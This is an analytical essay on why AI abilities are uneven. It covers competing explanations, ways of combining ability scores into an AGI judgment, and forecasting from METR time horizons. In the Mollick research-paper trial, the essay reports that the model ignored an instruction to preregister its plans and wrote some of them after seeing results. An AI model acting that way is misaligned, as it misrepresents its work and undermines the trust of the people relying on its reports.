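Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts even that. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested the rule and that it mostly reflects what AI researchers find interesting. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves tasks that are hard for people or for computers, but not for both.

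This kind of selection can produce a strong pattern from nothing. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy and hard for people and for AI. The correlation between the two difficulties is zero. If researchers ignore nine-tenths of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, only 10 of each remain, and the correlation becomes

(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / 110² = −0.82.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, includes many tasks that are hard for both people and agents. Of the tasks it estimates would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour. This pattern is the opposite of Moravec's rule. But only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for agents, so many tasks were still easy only for people. The test covers only computer work, and a wider sample might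 give a different result.

Narayanan's other objections concern the evolutionary story itself. Until deep learning greatly improved object recognition in about 2012, people cited computer vision as an old skill that machines couldn't match. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning before Moravec's book appeared, but they needed faster hardware. Narayanan also denies that reasoning is easy for computers. The programs Moravec praised, such as STRIPS, could plan how to stack blocks, but such programs fail outside closed domains with fixed rules. Open-ended reasoning requires common sense, which is supposed to be one of the old, hard skills. If so, reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can acquire without the older ones.

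Moravec could fairly reply that 2012 was still decades after computers had learned to play checkers, but he gave no way to tell in advance when an evolutionarily old skill would stop being hard. His argument is more useful for explaining why people misjudge difficulty than for predicting what AI will learn next.

### What nobody writes down

Language models learn mainly from records, and people don't record most of what they know. According to The Indian Express, the internet documents what people do in the digital world but contains comparatively little about the physical one. Much practical knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully explain it.

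LeCun has tried to estimate how much experience is missing. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* gives the version from 2024, which compares the text used to train a large model with what a four-year-old has seen:

- **Text:** 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes.
- **Vision:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes per second = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

By this count, the child has received about 58 times as much data, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the text. According to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), the rate of 20 million bytes per second comes from assuming that each eye has a million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second.

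The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun revised his estimate in 2026, putting both the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes. His figure for text had grown fivefold, and the two equal figures don't support the article's title. If the waking hours are the same, his new figure for vision implies about 1.7 million bytes per second, less than a tenth of the old rate. Other estimates for the optic nerves range from 1 to 10 million bits per second, which would give the child between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes, less than his figure for text. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the child's visual input or the text is larger.

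Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, so a better estimate of the rate wouldn't settle the matter. Fridman objected in the interview that language is already highly compressed and may contain far more knowledge per byte than video. LeCun accepts that video is more redundant, but he considers this an advantage because a system that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs redundancy. That may be true, but by LeCun's method a child who looks at a blank wall for an hour receives as much data as one who watches somebody cook. Children born blind receive none of this visual data, yet they learn that cups fall and that people can't walk through shut doors.

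Language models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children do, according to Frank (2023), who lists three possible reasons why children need so much less. Children may start with some concepts already in place, they can connect words with what they see and touch, and they learn in conversation with people who respond to them. The first reason involves evolution. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) summarises a conversation in which Karpathy warns against comparing models with animals, which are products of a very different optimisation process, and uses zebras as an example. A newborn zebra can walk within hours, so it can't have learned much of that skill from its own experience.

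The argument that these failures come from missing training data is stronger when it doesn't rely on byte counts. Bhatia's puzzle model failed on easy boards that were almost certainly absent from its training data, and Figure's robot did far better in unfamiliar homes after training on videos of human behaviour. But missing data explains failures on word questions less well, because the web contains plenty of text about cars and car washes, and some models answer such questions reliably without any experience of driving.

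### World models

More text might not help if models don't learn the right kind of thing from it. LeCun thinks they lack a world model, which he defines as something that takes the state of the world at time *t* and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

A system with a good world model can plan by predicting the results of different actions before it acts. It could answer the car-wash question without having been trained on car washes. It would predict that walking leaves the person at the car wash and the car at home, recognize that this doesn't achieve the goal, and consider driving instead.

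According to LeCun and Manyika, a pure language model doesn't search for an answer in this way, so developers have to train it for every situation it may meet, and they can cover the common questions but never all the unusual ones. LeCun says a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" when a user asks a question its training didn't cover.

LeCun doesn't think developers can fix this by applying the same training method to video. A model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and a system that tries to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's alternative is to predict an abstract description of the scene that leaves out unpredictable details. When a bottle of water falls, for example, such a system should predict that it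 will land and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will go. According to The Next Web, he says AMI's models can already spot physically impossible events in videos.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, puts more weight on how people learn. In The Yale Review, she argues that people actively seek information, intervene in the world and care about the results, while a language model passively predicts tokens. LeCun describes babies learning in this active way. At about eight months, they throw one toy after another from their high chairs and watch it fall, and by ten months they have learned that unsupported objects drop. Mitchell concludes from the bizarre errors of AI models that their world models, if they have any, are "not like ours".

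Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the opposite view in a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes. He said that a network trained to predict text accurately learns a world model, because text reflects the world that people write about. Predicting the next sentence of a story in which somebody drops a glass requires some knowledge of glass, but not enough to catch one, so both sides may be partly right. Mitchell's conclusion is hard to test, since almost any unusual mistake would support it. LeCun's claim is more definite, but he no longer counts a system as a pure language model if it generates many candidate answers and selects the best. If many of today's systems work this way, his argument applies to less of the AI that people use.

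### Answers that a program can check

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a different rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku may take an hour to finish, but anyone can quickly confirm that the solution is correct. Other claims are easy to make and hard to check, such as the claim that a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy, which would take years to test. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily people or programs can verify the results. He lists five conditions that help:

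- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check closely reflects the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists similar conditions: the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward. He argues that programmers could once automate only what they could specify as exact steps, whereas developers can now automate whatever they can verify. In his view, this is why AI has improved much faster at mathematics and programming than at creative work, strategy and tasks that require common sense.

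The number of attempts matters because training needs at least one success to reward. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, 64 attempts give a 6% chance of at least one success, while 5,000 attempts give more than 99%. Computers can run thousands of attempts at a programming problem in parallel. A single robot that needs two minutes per attempt would have to work nonstop for about a week to make 5,000. Wei also thinks progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

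Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which meet his first four conditions. But as he notes, tests without checkable answers rarely become benchmarks. His evidence therefore lacks a comparison group of popular tests with hard-to-check answers, which is much the same selection problem that affects Moravec's rule.

The law also can't explain everything that models do well. They wrote fluent prose before training on verifiable rewards became important, even though no program can reliably score prose. Karpathy allows for this, saying that models can acquire such skills less dependably by imitation or by generalising from other training. It also isn't always clear in advance what a program can check. O'Reilly warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

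Narayanan also sees the lack of verifiers as a possible limit on reasoning. A program can play millions of chess games and find out at once who won, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which were good. This makes chess easier for AI than law, regardless of how old the skills are. People seem to face the same limits.

### What developers work on

Even when a task is checkable, someone has to decide to train a model on it. Karpathy emphasised this in a 2026 talk, saying that users are "slightly at the mercy" of whatever companies put into the training mix, according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. His example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He attributes the improvement to the training data that OpenAI chose. *2025 LLM Year in Review* contains the same idea, contrasting human brains, shaped by the survival of a tribe in the jungle,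 with models shaped by imitating text, collecting rewards in mathematics puzzles and winning users' votes.

If this is right, a skill should improve soon after somebody measures it publicly or pays for it. Claude was strong at programming and weak at vision in early 2026, which fits this explanation because Anthropic concentrated on programming. Qwen's results also fit, since its scores rose much more on BabyVision than on other visual tests.

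This explanation is hard to disprove because it can account for almost any result. Companies don't publish what they train on, so whenever a skill improves, someone can say that developers must have worked on it. Developers' attention also depends on the other causes, because a company is more likely to work on a skill if it has data and a way to score the results. Attention can also take years to produce results. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, as Narayanan points out, and they have only recently become common enough for politicians to propose banning them.

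An experiment could separate the effect of developers' attention from that of checkable answers. Researchers could invent 40 kinds of simple task whose answers a program can score, publish a random 20 as a benchmark, and keep the rest secret. If the next models improved only on the published tasks, attention would be the better explanation. If they improved equally on both sets, the cause would have to be more general.

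### What each explanation predicts

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) makes some of these ideas measurable in order to estimate which American jobs AI could automate. It uses differences in performance between people as a proxy for evolution, on the reasoning that people differ little at skills evolution had a long time to optimise, such as touch, and differ more at newer ones. The proxy is imperfect, since nearly every adult in countries with good schools can read a street sign, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. The index also has separate measures for the amount of data, tacit knowledge, and how efficiently the brain does a task compared with a neural network.

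For simple tasks that AI models fail, the explanations lead to roughly these predictions:

| Explanation | Gaps that should close first | Gaps that should close last |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Mathematics, logic, invented games | Seeing, moving and handling objects |
| Missing data | Skills that people describe online or that companies can record | Skills that depend on touch or tacit knowledge |
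| No world model | Familiar questions | New situations that require predicting the effects of actions |
| Checkable answers | Any task that a program can score quickly, including visual puzzles | Tact, taste and long-term strategy |
| Developer attention | Tasks with a famous benchmark or paying customers | Tasks that nobody measures |

Together, the explanations based on checkable answers and developer attention best fit the 2026 results for on-screen tasks. Both predict the rapid rise in BabyVision scores, because the answers are easy to score and companies had begun to advertise their results. The evolutionary explanation predicts slower progress on all visual tasks. Its supporters can fairly object that humans did not evolve to read metro maps or unfold paper cubes, but this also makes the puzzles poor evidence for the theory.

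ARC-AGI-3 is harder for LeCun to explain. A player has to discover what each key does and then use that knowledge to plan, which is close to his definition of building a world model. In 2024 LeCun said that language models could plan, if at all, only "in a very primitive way", but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's memory features. However, the games take place on small grids that a few symbols can describe exactly, so Astra's result is weak evidence about how models handle spilled water or crumpled sheets.

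Analog clocks help to separate the effect of checkable answers from the effect of developers' attention. A program can draw a million clocks and record the correct time for each, so if checkable answers were enough, models should have learned to read clocks early. Yet the best model in Stanford's 2026 AI Index read analog clocks correctly only about half the time. A lack of attention is the more likely reason, since few customers need a chatbot to read a clock.

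Robots' continued trouble with household chores fits most of the explanations. The skills evolved long ago, the data are scarce, the consequences of each movement are hard to predict, and attempts are slow to run and score. A lack of attention is an unlikely cause, since companies have been working hard on the problem. The order in which robots learned their skills is more helpful for choosing between the explanations. Animals were running long before any of them had hands that could fold a towel, so by Moravec's argument running should be harder to reproduce. But a humanoid ran 100 metres in less time than any human has while robots were still failing at simple chores about half the time. Running is easier than chores to simulate and score. Figure's trial showed that data matter too.

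GPT-5.4 failed about half of the questions about errands that require an object to be present, such as taking a car to be washed, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same few months, got them all right. Neither evolution nor a general lack of bodily experience can explain that difference, since none of the three models has a body. The difference must come from how the companies built or trained the models, but outsiders can't tell whether any company deliberately targeted such questions. Public attention alone doesn't seem to be enough to fix these failures, since GPT-5.5 still said to walk to the car wash in Opper's later poll.

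## Judging general intelligence when abilities are uneven

A model that writes good software but tells a user who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash can seem close to general intelligence or nowhere near it, depending on how one combines its strengths and weaknesses into an overall judgment. This is easiest to see with a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that comes with its own scores, because anyone can combine those scores by a different rule and compare the results.

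### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over decades by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

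The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Evaluators grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, so two evaluators may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues published these scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with a maximum of 10 points per ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
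| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage means keeping new information, such as an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Retrieval means recalling what the model learned in training. Both models scored zero on the part of the retrieval test that measures whether they avoid making things up.

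Simple visual puzzles, such as rotating a shape in the mind, folding a flat pattern into a cube or finding the way through a maze, fall under two skills that together make up only 3% of the total score. GPT-5 got none of those points, but a model could fail every such puzzle and still score 97%.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't count physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that it leaves out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs, which is reasonable, but it means that a robot's failure to fold a towel doesn't affect the score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensory and motor abilities half the weight, so a system that averaged 57% on the cognitive half and scored zero on the other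 would get 28.5%.

The profiles are also old. Nobody seems to have published one for the leading models of late 2026.

### Averages and the weakest ability

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which is equivalent to taking the arithmetic mean of the ten ability scores. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score lowers it a lot. The minimum is the score of the weakest ability. The last column of the table below shows a scenario from *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), in which GPT-5's memory storage score rises from 0% to 30% and its other scores stay the same.

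| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with better memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% | 30% |

GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI by the arithmetic mean, with double GPT-4's score, but the other two rules showed no progress between the two models. The improvement in memory then adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from zero to more than half of the full score.

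The right rule for combining scores depends on how tasks use the abilities. Suppose each score is the probability that an ability works when a task needs it. If every task uses just one ability, and all ten are needed equally often, the arithmetic mean is the share of tasks that succeed. If every task needs all ten abilities, and they fail independently, the success rate is the product of the scores, so a single score of zero makes every task fail. Real tasks are somewhere in between, because they need some abilities and not others. For example, managing a project requires remembering what happened last week, while proofreading a letter doesn't.

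Fourati's answer is to use a whole range of rules. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean with exponent *r* is

M(r) = [ (1/n) Σ sᵢʳ ]^(1/r).

It is the arithmetic mean at r = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *r* approaches 0, and punishes low scores more heavily as *r* falls further. Fourati averages M(r) over all values from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He worked from a slightly earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

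Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total can mislead, using the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage. They say this system would be "functionally impaired" by a kind of amnesia. Fourati's measure would give it about 38%, which is arguably a better description of an assistant that forgets everything overnight, though the choice of the range from −1 to 1 is arbitrary.

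Scores of zero also cause technical problems. Fourati lists a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but only because he replaces the zero with one millionth so that the formulas still work. Replacing it with one billionth would give about 8%. This choice affects his combined score much less.

Fourati supports the lower figures by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and that GPT-4's figure of 7% is close to its 6% score on another reasoning test. This is weak evidence because he uses a different test for each model. The best ARC-AGI-2 scores also passed 90% in July 2026, and that does not show that those models were 90% of the way to AGI.

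A more basic problem with rules that penalise low scores is that the result depends on how finely the abilities are divided, so anyone can get a low score by dividing them until one scores zero. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback), which is worth only 1% of the total. If adaptation counted as an eleventh ability, GPT-5's minimum and geometric mean would stay at zero even after its memory improved.

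Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the full profile along with the total. That avoids the problem for readers who want to know what a system can do, but it doesn't settle whether the system is an AGI.

### Other standards

Morris and colleagues judge a system's progress towards AGI by its capability floor, the level it reaches in its weakest abilities. Their standard is close to the minimum in the table above and has the same weakness, since adding a skill to the list can lower the floor but never raise it. They don't treat the floor as a measure of impact. They expect that a very uneven system could transform some sectors long before its floor rises, provided the floor isn't too low. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but had no memory or ability to plan, for example, would be of limited use.

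They also suggest that unevenness changes how AI affects jobs. People can work alongside an uneven system by doing what it does badly. A smoother system might have little effect on employment until it becomes cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. They offer no data for this hypothesis.

ARC Prize's standard doesn't rely on a list of abilities. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This avoids arguments about how much weight to give each ability. But nobody can prove that a system meets the standard, because a single puzzle that no one has thought of yet could show that it falls short. By late 2026 such tasks still existed, at least for models without tools. Without tools, Kimi K3 scored far below adults on BabyVision, but it came much closer to them with Python, so the verdict also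 depends on whether the system may use code.

Economic definitions don't address most of these puzzles. OpenAI's definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, requires highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". This is another weighted average, with the weights set by what people will pay for. Misreading a clock would have almost no effect on a system's score, but failing at physical work could lower it a lot if physical jobs count. Hendrycks and colleagues object to defining AGI by profit, because the iPhone has earned billions and isn't generally intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered such a definition, with a threshold of $100 billion.

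These differences came up when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was AGI. Marcus co-authored Hendrycks's definition, which gives one reason for doubt, though it may not be his. The definition counts puzzles like ARC Prize's as on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 points. GPT-5 already had 7 of those points, so even Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 could add at most 3 to GPT-5's total.

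Astra also needed OpenAI's memory features for that result. Hendrycks and colleagues call strengths that compensate for a weakness elsewhere "capability contortions", such as a very long working memory in place of long-term storage. They argue that this becomes expensive and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Astra's memory features seem to be a workaround of this kind. They were good enough for games that take people about 20 minutes, but that doesn't show whether they would be good enough for a month of office work.

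### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick judges AI systems by giving them real work and seeing where a person still has to step in. In April 2025, he described OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as a form of "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025), meaning they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that it often took an expert to know where to trust them. In September 2026, he wrote in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance (Mollick, 2026).

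*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post on Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, applies a more explicit standard to Anthropic's next model. It defines AGI as matching the typical human expert in most of the intellectual work people do on computers. Mollick acknowledges that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI and says its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

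He found them by giving the model large projects:

- **A literature course.** Fable rebuilt a famously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on all 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told but noticed none of them itself.
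- **A research paper.** Fable found that new company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the research design was clever and ahead of what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also told it to register its plans publicly in advance, which it didn't do, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.
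- **A business.** Fable screened 22 ideas and used public records from 201 local governments to start a newsletter for equipment sales reps. It put its own chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, was impressed by the plan but stopped before the launch, so the trial doesn't show whether the model could run the business.

The gaps in taste and editing fit the idea that models learn most easily what a program can check. A program that can count a paper's pages can't easily determine which 150 to delete. The failure to register the study is different, because Mollick had asked for a definite step and anyone could have checked whether the model took it.

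Mollick's trials are closer to ordinary work than any puzzle, but much less controlled. He chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and had no human experts do the same projects for comparison. No person has fully checked the research paper. "Jagged AGI" is also a loose label, since it covers both o3 and a far more capable model released about 19 months later. Mollick doesn't expect the label to apply forever, and Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, quotes him wondering "a bit anxiously" how long this phase will last.

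### Whether failing a child's task should count

If a system does expert legal work but can't count the blocks in a picture, one reason to count that failure against its general intelligence is that simple skills are often steps in harder tasks. If a job has 20 steps that all depend on the same simple skill, and the system gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete the job without a mistake only about 36% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point when they compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts.

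Poor common sense can also make expert skill more dangerous. Morris and colleagues describe a system that is superhuman in a narrow field but has little awareness of context. It may pursue exactly the goal it was given without anticipating the consequences.

But people can be generally intelligent despite large gaps in their abilities. A blind historian would score zero on visual processing, and therefore zero overall if her scores were combined by the geometric mean or the minimum, which would be an absurd measure of her intelligence. She can also use a screen reader, just as a model can write code to measure a picture. And a task that is easy for children isn't necessarily easy for other kinds of minds, so failing it is no more proof of low intelligence than a person missing a checkmate that a chess program finds instantly.

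The comparison with the historian has limits, because she knows she can't see the page and asks for help. Models often misread a picture and still describe it with complete confidence, and a gap is much more serious when the system doesn't detect it.

Claude Opus 4.6 did very badly on BabyVision without code but was strong at programming and car-wash-style questions, so its poor vision evidently did little damage to those abilities. A lack of long-term memory, by contrast, affects almost any work that continues from one day to the next. It seems reasonable to give a failure at a child's task more weight when other abilities depend on the same skill. The age at which people learn a skill is a poor guide to how much an AI's other abilities depend on it.

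### Why averages mislead users

An average score can also mislead someone choosing a system for a particular job, who may not care whether it is an AGI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI system to a bridge on pylons. The pylons are tasks it can answer correctly, and the planks between them are tasks where it has to infer answers from what it knows nearby. Long planks sag more, so errors are worst in the middle of a wide gap.

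Suppose the bridge alternates between planks of 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the planks gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short planks and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A walker who considers any plank over 6 metres unsafe should stay off the bridge, even though it looks safe by the engineer's average. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the planks to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance. If the walker can see the pylons, even the original bridge is useful, because they can cross the short planks and avoid the long ones.

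The bridge exaggerates the problem for some users, since it assumes that their tasks are spread evenly along its length. Many people learn to use AI mostly where it works well. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, puts the argument in terms of each organisation's own mix of tasks, which allows for both cases. If a benchmark gives task *i* a weight pᵢ, an organisation gives it a weight qᵢ, and the average loss on that task is Lᵢ, the extra loss in use is

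Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) Lᵢ.

For the bridge, this is −0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 1.8 metres, the difference between 6.8 and 5.

Suppose a system makes mistakes on 2% of questions about text and 30% of questions about charts. In a benchmark, 90% of the questions are about text and 10% are about charts, while in an insurance office, 40% are about text and 60% are about charts.

| | Text questions | Chart questions | Overall error rate |
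|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 30% | |
| Share of benchmark | 90% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Share of office's work | 40% | 60% | 18.8% |

The extra loss is (0.4 − 0.9) × 2 + (0.6 − 0.1) × 30 = 14 percentage points. For an office that works only with text, the same formula gives −2.8 points, so the benchmark overstates the system's error rate there. If the system had the same error rate on both tasks, every office would get the benchmark's error rate, whatever the weights.

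The weights also affect which improvements look worthwhile. Halving the errors on text would lower the benchmark's error rate by 0.9 points, and cutting the errors on charts from 30% to 20% would lower it by 1 point. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would see little difference between the two. For the insurance office, the first improvement would lower the error rate by 0.4 points and the second by 6.

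Gans therefore recommends that providers report results by category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights. This works only if the categories match where the system fails. A score for "chart questions" won't much help an office that has only clock-like dials if the system reads bar charts well and dials badly. Gans, quoted in The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, says that every technology is good at some things and bad at others, but with AI "we don't know which is which".

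## Forecasting from an uneven profile

A forecaster who relies on one overall trend can make the same mistake as the insurance office that relied on a benchmark's average. AI's progress on software tasks, for example, may be a poor guide to its progress in driving. A single weak ability can hold up a job even if AI speeds up everything else. AI can also do damage through one strong ability long before it is generally intelligent.

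### Time horizons in different domains

Many forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks against the clock. It then fits a curve. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance of success is

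P = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(t/h))),

where β measures how much harder tasks get each time their length doubles. On METR's original tasks β averages about 0.6, so a model that completes one-hour tasks half the time should complete two-hour tasks 35% of the time and four-hour tasks 23%.

The curve doesn't show how uneven performance is, even within software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

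*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examined whether other kinds of task follow the same trend. Without running new experiments, METR inferred horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people. Where it had results for single tasks or for easy and hard subsets, it estimated both *h* and β. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed that β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It used a separate method for self-driving.

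| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, that put computer use almost two years behind software, and the gap will stay the same if both keep growing at the same rate. Self-driving doubled 0.6 times a year, while software doubled about three times, so the error from applying the software trend to driving would grow about fivefold every year.

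The figure for computer use was uncertain. It came mainly from OSWorld, a set of short desktop tasks for which METR had only overall scores, and 75% of the failures examined in the OSWorld paper involved inaccurate mouse clicks. For questions about videos, METR could not calculate a useful horizon because longer videos were barely harder.

METR doesn't seem to have repeated the comparison, but later scores allow a rough update. In an undated essay, Epoch AI put the best systems at a little over 40% on OSWorld and people at about 73%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version, according to *OSWorld 2.0*. Those tasks take a person about two minutes, so with METR's usual β the score corresponds to a horizon of about 13 minutes. The paper's new benchmark has longer tasks, which take a median of 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the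 tasks under 45 minutes and none of those over 163 minutes. If the tasks under 45 minutes take half an hour on average, the scores on them correspond to a horizon of about seven minutes.

In May 2026, METR warned that its software tasks no longer gave reliable measurements above 16 hours, which is 70 to 140 times as long as those two estimates. The comparison is crude and involves different models, but the gap between software and computer use seems to be about as wide as in 2025, even though computer use has improved a great deal.

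### When longer tasks are not much harder

A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

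Task length matters even less in ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points from an average of 60%. METR's β of 0.6 implies a relationship about seven times as steep.

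When the curve is this flat, a time horizon depends almost entirely on how good the work has to be. Under the formulas Mertens and colleagues fitted, success falls to 50% at about 100 hours of human work if the output only has to be minimally sufficient, but at about 2.6 hours if it has to match an average worker's.

The slopes also differed between occupations, and in roughly half of the job families task length made no detectable difference. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relationship can't be carried over between domains. They project that models will do 88% to 97% of such tasks acceptably by 2030 if the trend continues. But the sample excluded physical work and any task on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save less than 10% of the time, so it probably left out many of the areas where models are weakest.

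### How the slowest part limits the whole

Suppose AI does 90% of a job 100 times faster and the other 10% takes as long as before. The job now takes

0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109

of the original time, so it is only about 9 times faster. Even if the first 90% took no time at all, the job would be only 10 times faster. Doubling the speed of the slow part, by contrast, would make the job 17 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and it is why METR wrote that the date and speed of automation will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires.

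AI research matters most to forecasters, because AI that speeds up its own development could make every other trend steeper. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of that research and development. Both findings are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The findings are consistent, because even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

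A later assessment found a larger effect. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and concluded in November that the company was improving its models faster than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and says METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On those figures, AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with the earlier estimate of 1.35.

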